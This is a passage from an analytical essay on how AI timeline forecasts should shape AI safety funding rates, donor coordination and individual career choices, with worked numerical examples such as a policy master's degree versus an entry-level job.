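In Cook and Corlouer's model, someone who expects AI soon should usually spend soon. But saving for a late arrival, which is "playing to your outs" with money, can be best if success is very unlikely now and would become much more likely with preparation that could be done in a few decades. The yearly risk of other catastrophes must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In their example, the median arrival date is 2030, but success would have had only a 0.1% chance in 2022, the yearly discount is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence.

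If the chance of success would stay close to zero however much anyone spent this century, the exception doesn't apply, and steady spending is better. The exception also doesn't apply to a funder with enough money to reach the steep part of the curve before 2030. She should spend quickly until she gets there.

It can also make sense to bet on early arrival. A funder with a median timeline of 2050 may still do best to spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence quickly fades or becomes expensive. Access to AI companies might be this kind of influence. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research on this bet because, unlike a bet on late arrival, it can only be made now.

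People can also save their labour to some extent, by spending a year on training or recruitment that makes later years more productive, instead of on direct work. In a second model, Cook and Corlouer treat skills, people and trust as a stock that grows until somebody uses it up on urgent tasks, such as adding safety measures to current systems. In this model, people should use 5–10% of the stock each year if the median timeline is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

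### How the results have aged

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2022, Cook counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. A 2030 median was also eight years away when the essay appeared and is about four years away now, so a funder can't use the 35% figure to decide what to do in 2026.

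The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". At the end of November 2022 he added a version that draws nearly all of them at random from ranges and looks for a spending schedule that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. Those rates are still higher than the rates at which funders were spending, but far below most of those in the table's 2030 column. Cook warned that he had used few random samples.

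Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, was how it treated other people's research. The model assumes the funder pays for all new research, but universities and companies also do some. It also leaves out policies that might delay AI, and assumes that returns to spending don't change over time. At the time, funders had too few staff to assess proposals and too few projects that could grow, so returns to large grants might improve as the field developed.

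The results in the table also assume that there is no "fire alarm", Cook and Corlouer's term for a clear warning just before AI arrives. U would be 36% higher if the funder could spend 10% of her money in the six months after an alarm, and 56% higher if she could spend 20% in the year after. To their surprise, the possibility of an alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand.

Even so, Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy very little research after the alarm. They expected panic, and thought that only a few people inside the leading company might have the access needed to help. Their exponent for research is 0.05, so ten times as much money buys only 12% more research. The exponent would have to be much higher if money could hire AI researchers, as in Forethought's scenario. There could be a very good reason to save money for the end if it will buy large amounts of skilled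 AI labour then, but there is little reason to if it will buy nearly as little as Cook and Corlouer assumed.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, found a flaw in this part of the model. Lowering the exponent is meant to make spending less effective, but its effect depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $500 million and the model counts in millions, lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the output from about 6.5 to 1.4. If it counts in billions, the same change raises the output from 0.81 to 0.97. Cook acknowledged the problem but had not recalculated the results with a corrected model. The table is unaffected because it includes no spending after an alarm.

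### More than one donor

Trammell also questioned the assumption that there is only one funder. A donor who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other donors will respond, as well as find the best spending schedule. Cook thought this was a fair point but considered the simplification good enough for AI risk, because the donors share a goal.

Donors who share a goal can still disagree about when to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies donors who fund the same public good but differ in how strongly they prefer benefits now to benefits later. In the simplest cases, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. An earlier version of the paper found that patient funders often invest all their money for long periods. Impatient donors have an advantage because they spend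 first and their spending can't be undone.

Differences over timelines could have a similar effect, since a donor who expects AI soon also values early spending more. Suppose Ana has $60 million and Ben has $40 million. Ana wants 70% of the combined $100 million spent by 2028, while Ben, who expects AI later, wants only 40% spent by then. Ana spends all her money early. That is already more early spending than Ben wanted, so he saves all of his money.

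Now suppose Ana has only $30 million and Ben has $70 million. She again spends everything early, and he adds $10 million to bring early spending to the total he prefers. If Ana received another $5 million and spent it early too, Ben could cut his early spending to about $7 million, and the total would rise by only $2 million. A small donor who spends early may therefore speed up a field less than she thinks, if a large funder adjusts to her spending.

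The rates in Cook and Corlouer's table are also targets for everyone's combined budget. If the best rate is 12% a year but everyone else spends 3%, a donor with a twentieth of the money could give it all away this year and total spending would still be below 8%. If everyone else were overspending, her best choice might be to give nothing.

The wider literature on patient philanthropy is about when donors should invest now to give more later. The argument for patience is strongest when donors care about future people as much as present ones and good opportunities will still exist after their money has grown. Cook and Corlouer reported that previous estimates suggested spending just over 1% of capital a year, and they thought these estimates gave too little weight to AI timelines. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, had already warned that donors must allow for the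 effect of their spending schedule on others who fund the same good.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also models all donors as a single donor, whose spending can change only once a decade. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the model can't distinguish a donor who should spend everything by 2027 from one who should wait until 2035.

### What the largest funders are doing

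Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend much faster. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, gives a possible wave of new donations as a second reason for the hurry, besides short timelines. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. This can fit with Forethought's advice. A funder who cares most about 2035 may still want to spend heavily in 2026, because the organisations that will use large sums in the 2030s have to start growing now.

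At Coefficient Giving, one team plans for AI arriving within the next few years, while others hedge across timelines. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a grant that will still fund work in 2029. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions, giving the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after their first conversation.

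Staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on the organisation's giving. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. On a two-year timeline, that delay could use up half the time available. A grantmaker's labour can therefore be very valuable even when an extra dollar in the fund adds little.

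One reader who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled by this, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well immediately. The author replied that some good organisations were waiting for a review, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some also wanted to depend less on a single funder, and money from elsewhere was harder to find. So a dollar from an independent donor may still be valuable, even to an organisation that the largest funder likes.

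The OpenAI Foundation is spending a much smaller share of its wealth. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion and that it planned to give at least $1 billion that year across all its causes. That is at least 0.8% of the stake. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that the foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but set no time frame. Giving that away at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 and is still building up its staff, and it may have good reasons not to sell its shares quickly. Still, its planned pace is much closer to that of patient philanthropy than to any of the schedules Cook and Corlouer calculated for a 2030 median.

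### Money from AI shares

A far larger sum may be coming. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. If the founders gave away 5% of their pledged money each year, that would be $5.6 billion, about three times what the AI safety funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Much of the money will probably go to other causes, but a quarter of it would still add $1.4 billion a year.

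Little of this money can reach new projects before the end of 2027. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, and then somebody has to find projects, and the projects have to hire staff. KSL quotes Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that connects donors with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors feel more urgency, but says that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

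This wealth can affect spending before it arrives. Existing donors have less reason to save for 2030 if others will have plenty to give by then, and Coefficient Giving is already preparing organisations for the new money. Money can also buy some useful things quickly. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing power for experiments and on salaries high enough to compete for the best people. Both could help before 2027, although higher pay adds little safety work overall if it only moves people between safety teams.

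On short timelines, the new wealth makes money less scarce mostly for large, well-connected organisations, and less so for work the new donors don't want to support. Some people in the field worry that those who became rich from Anthropic will favour technical research over campaigns to restrain AI companies. If they are right, an independent donor who supports such campaigns could still have a lot of leverage in 2027.

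The money is also not certain to arrive. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, but that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October amid fears of an AI bubble. A field that expands by relying on one company's share price could end up with many more people and much less money, as it did after FTX collapsed.

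Forethought notes that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, because longer timelines leave more chance of a crash or of other companies overtaking them. Suppose a fund's $1 billion in AI shares would grow to $3 billion if AI were about to arrive in 2027, but fall to $300 million in a slump that delayed it until 2035. The fund would have more money in the 2027 case, when there would be less time to spend it and organisations would have had less time to grow. A funder who accepts Forethought's advice to focus on 2035 therefore has a reason to sell some of her AI shares now, even if she expects their price to rise. The reason is weaker if she thinks AI labour will be for sale on a short timeline too, since she might then be able to spend the whole $3 billion in a few months.

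## What follows for a particular decision under a particular forecast?

Choosing between a job and a master's degree requires a forecast as well as a view about leverage. People who have studied AI for years still disagree by decades about when the decisive changes will come, and they forecast different milestones.

### Forecasts in 2026

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo give much earlier dates than Ord does. Ord gives earlier dates than the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May.

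| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
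| Expert panel | AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |

The panel's milestone is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. It is easy to quote 2050 and forget the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives the figures in the table, and puts the even-odds date at around 2057. (This treats the separate median answers as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

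A single year leaves out most of Kokotajlo's forecast. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains why he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. In early 2026 he saw AI systems complete software projects that would have taken people months, provided the results were easy to check. He gives 30% for a slightly weaker milestone, at which the leading company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. He also warns that his views are unstable and had shifted noticeably in the week before he published them.

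Greenblatt's median dates for the weaker milestone and for AI that beats top experts across the board are about 3.5 years apart. Yet he expects the second to follow the first after only about 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and together those chances push the later median back. Reaching the first milestone early also makes it more likely that the second will follow quickly. A researcher who planned by subtracting one median from the other would expect twice as much time as Greenblatt does for using automated researchers on safety.

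### How far the dates have moved

The Kokotajlo forecast in the table was soon out of date. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went much further. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

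The new evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and his colleagues published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

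Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite view from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI completes much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply. The views differ partly because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while the November forecast relies heavily on Anthropic's progress. AI could also speed up a research team a good deal by doing many short tasks, so both sets of observations may be accurate.

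Company leaders mostly favor the early dates. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He admits choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 30% chance that an AI will train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

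These leaders have an interest in sounding confident, but their recent record is decent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. The expert panel also underestimated progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR reported a system at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though doing well on software tasks falls far short of outperforming professionals in every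 office job.

A planner also has to check what a forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the April, August and November updates, decided in August to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Suppose a planner accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if development is that fast. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development, which would lower the probability to 10%. She should then use a probability of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% in her planning.

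### When the important decisions fall

A planner can use the dates of the important decisions instead of AI's arrival date, as *Timelines to what?* proposes. The essay, by EA Forum user tlevin, appeared in the Coefficient Giving newsletter Multiplier.

The essay multiplies each period's share in Greenblatt's split of decision importance by a guess at leverage, then rescales the results.

| Period | Importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Rescaled |
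|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share of important decisions gets the largest weight. It is favoured because it is more neglected and more predictable, but the size of the multipliers has little support. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. The author says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong, and finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

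The two columns also don't match exactly, because the multipliers are for worlds in which AI arrives early or late, whereas Greenblatt's percentages are for the years in which people make decisions. For example, a treaty signed in 2028 might matter mainly because AI arrives in 2034. Few people could have worked on the treaty before it was signed, which suggests a high multiplier. But if governments could renegotiate it in 2031 with far more expert help, the early work would matter less.

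If importance is spread evenly within each period, weighting by leverage moves the midpoint of the distribution to about the start of 2030. Only about 22% of the unweighted importance falls before that date. Delaney also favors earlier dates, suggesting a focus on 30th-percentile timelines, though his percentile refers to AI's arrival. His rule gives very different dates for different forecasts: early 2029 for Greenblatt's or Kokotajlo's, around 2033 for Ord's and around 2044 for the expert panel's. These are interpolated from the dates each forecast gives.

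### A master's degree in public policy

The essay's example is a person who could either start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, after which employers would care more about the rest of her record. Her effectiveness is otherwise constant.

Suppose she plans around a single date, the end of 2033, and counts only the years before it. The job gives her seven years of work. The degree leaves her five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven years, so the options tie.

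The job and the degree are no longer tied when the forecast covers a range of dates. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, she gets two years of work from the job and none from the degree. If it arrives at the end of 2036 or later, she gets ten years from the job and 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 from the degree. In the essay's calculation with a full distribution of dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Using decision importance instead, the degree costs her the 15 points before 2029 and gains her 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, or 18 points. It wins, though only by 63 points to 60 over the whole decade. (Some of the 15 points belong to the last months of 2026, which neither option affects, so her true loss is slightly smaller.)

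With the leverage multipliers, those first two years are worth 45 points instead of 15, while the gain from the degree is still 18, so the degree is now a net loss of 27 points. It would have to double her later effectiveness to break even.

The result depends nearly entirely on the multiplier of 3, but the break-even value is only 1.2, since 15 × 1.2 = 18. On these assumptions, anyone who thinks early work has even a quarter more leverage than work in the following eight years should take the job, whether or not she trusts the survey's exact figure.

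She may still worry that early work has less leverage because it has too little time to succeed. Suppose it has either three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036 or only a fifth as much. Its average leverage relative to that later work then exceeds 1.2 if she gives the threefold case more than about a 36% chance. If the alternative to threefold leverage is equal leverage, any chance above 10% is enough.

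The assumption that her effectiveness stays constant is more doubtful. A new graduate in her first policy job spends much of the time learning how the office works. If she would achieve less than 40% as much per year in 2027 and 2028 as in later years, her loss falls below 18 points and the degree is the better choice, even with the threefold multiplier.

She could also take the job now and study in 2029 and 2030. She would lose half of the importance in 2029–2032, or 12.5 points, and gain 40% of the remaining 32.5, or 13. The two nearly cancel out, so she would give up little by taking the job and deciding again in two years, with better evidence about AI and herself.

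The essay's author is on a four-year leave from a master's course and will probably not go back, but doesn't advise everyone against such degrees. A master's is fairly flexible and still helps if nothing decisive happens before 2029, whatever form AI takes. By the essay's reasoning, research aimed specifically at a late arrival is a worse option because it is less neglected and harder to target.

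### The same degree under other forecasts

We can repeat the calculation with the other forecasts if we pretend that all the important decisions fall in the period when AI arrives. Ord's shares come from drawing straight lines between the dates he gives. The panel's first two shares are guesses that fit its 20% chance by 2039, and the remaining 20% is its chance of no such AI this century.

| Forecast | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 | Early share after weighting | Break-even early multiplier |
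|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's decision importance | 15% | 45% | 40% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 48% | 24% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Ord | 10% | 34% | 56% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Expert panel | 2% | 13% | 65% | 15% | 2.6 |

Kokotajlo's forecast gives the four periods weights of about 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%. With these weights, the degree is the worse choice even if early work has no extra leverage. His November forecast would make the degree look even worse.

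Ord's forecast is much later than Kokotajlo's, but with a leverage multiplier of 3, both lead to the same advice for this student. They would lead to different advice if leverage were the same in every period.

Under the expert panel's forecast, the two options are nearly equal at a multiplier of 3, and the result depends on the 2036 cut-off. If the 40% gain never faded, and work after 2036 had a third of the leverage, the break-even multiplier would rise to 6.9 and the degree would be clearly better. Under Ord's forecast, it would rise only to 2.1. How long a qualification remains useful therefore matters a lot to someone who expects AI around the middle of the century, but hardly at all to someone with Kokotajlo's views.

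### Who is choosing

Delaney argues that people who agree completely about timelines should still specialise in different ones. Those who already work at leading AI developers or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers, when influence tends to grow quickly, so they would be in better positions if advanced AI arrived later.

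This gives each person a set of multipliers in addition to the field's. In an invented example, a senior researcher at an AI company has 10 units of influence a year until 2032, then 8, then 5 after 2036 as her company loses ground. An undergraduate has 0.1 units a year before 2029, then 1, 3 and 6. Both start from the same weighted distribution.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
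|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field as a whole | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Senior researcher | 49% | 27% | 17% | 7% |
| Undergraduate | 3% | 15% | 35% | 47% |

The researcher should look for work that can affect her company's next few systems. The undergraduate accepts that early work has three times the leverage for the field in general, but should still mostly prepare for the 2030s and beyond, because a multiplier of 3 can't make up for being unable to do much yet.

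But young people may underrate what they can do now. Operations, communications and newer areas of research sometimes take people with little experience. If the undergraduate's influence before 2029 were 0.5 instead of 0.1, that period's share would rise from 3% to 12%. She might reasonably spend a summer on something urgent without giving up her degree.

Age can also have the opposite effect. An official who retires in 2031 will no longer have her influence in 2035, though she could pass it on to somebody else. Her experience is most useful on short timelines, and if AI comes later, her best contribution may be to train a successor.

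Citizenship and permission to work matter because a few countries make most of the important decisions. An American can apply for a US government job this year, but a foreigner may first have to naturalise. She may not need to move, however. Delaney thinks policy in China and in middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI project) matters more on medium and longer timelines. A British or Indian civil servant who stays where she is may be well placed for those timelines.

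Contacts work in a similar way. Someone who knows ministers or company executives can get an idea in front of them within days, while the network of someone who knows many talented students will be more powerful in ten years. The 2023 list of considerations on the EA Forum adds a person's values to these factors. Nearly everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, so preventing one doesn't take unusual altruism. If AI that arrives later is more likely to be under human control, the remaining question may be how to use it, and people who care about strangers, animals or future generations may then have more to add that others wouldn't provide.

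Delaney asked forum readers to mark on a slider whether they favoured shorter or longer timelines, and called the slider very simplistic. One reader leaned towards short timelines because work for long ones can wait. The average answer would be of limited use to the researcher or the undergraduate, because each has a good reason to answer far from the average.

### Choices that don't depend on the forecast

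*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that people follow every change in the forecasts without needing to. It argues that if each update matters to a plan, the plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

The master's degree example partly supports this. At a threefold multiplier, the choice is the same under Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's, although their medians are eight years apart. A different estimate of leverage, or of how useful an inexperienced employee is, could change it. The student might learn more by spending a week talking to people who took the job than by spending it reading forecasts.

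Other plans are sensitive to AI timelines even when they are well designed. For example, switching from Ord's forecast to Greenblatt's could change whether Ord should write his next book.

A reader of Delaney's essay suggested using a table to find out which plans are sensitive to timelines. It would list concrete projects down the side and periods along the top, and rate each project's leverage in each period as high, medium or low. A project with high leverage in every period would be an unusually safe choice for someone unsure about timelines.

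Such a project may not exist, and doing decently whenever AI comes isn't a reason to choose a project. Suppose an emergency safeguard does 6 units of good if AI comes before 2029, 2 if it comes from 2029 to 2036, and none if it comes later. A training programme does 0.5, 2 and 4 units in the same periods, and a policy project does 2 in each.

| Project | Kokotajlo's forecast | Ord's forecast | Average of the two |
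|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency safeguard | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Training programme | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Policy project | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

We can evaluate the policy project without a forecast, but it isn't the best choice under either forecast. Someone who finds both forecasts equally credible should choose the training programme, even though it does poorly if AI comes before 2029. If she has worked on safeguards for ten years and would be twice as good at that work as at teaching, she should choose the safeguard instead.
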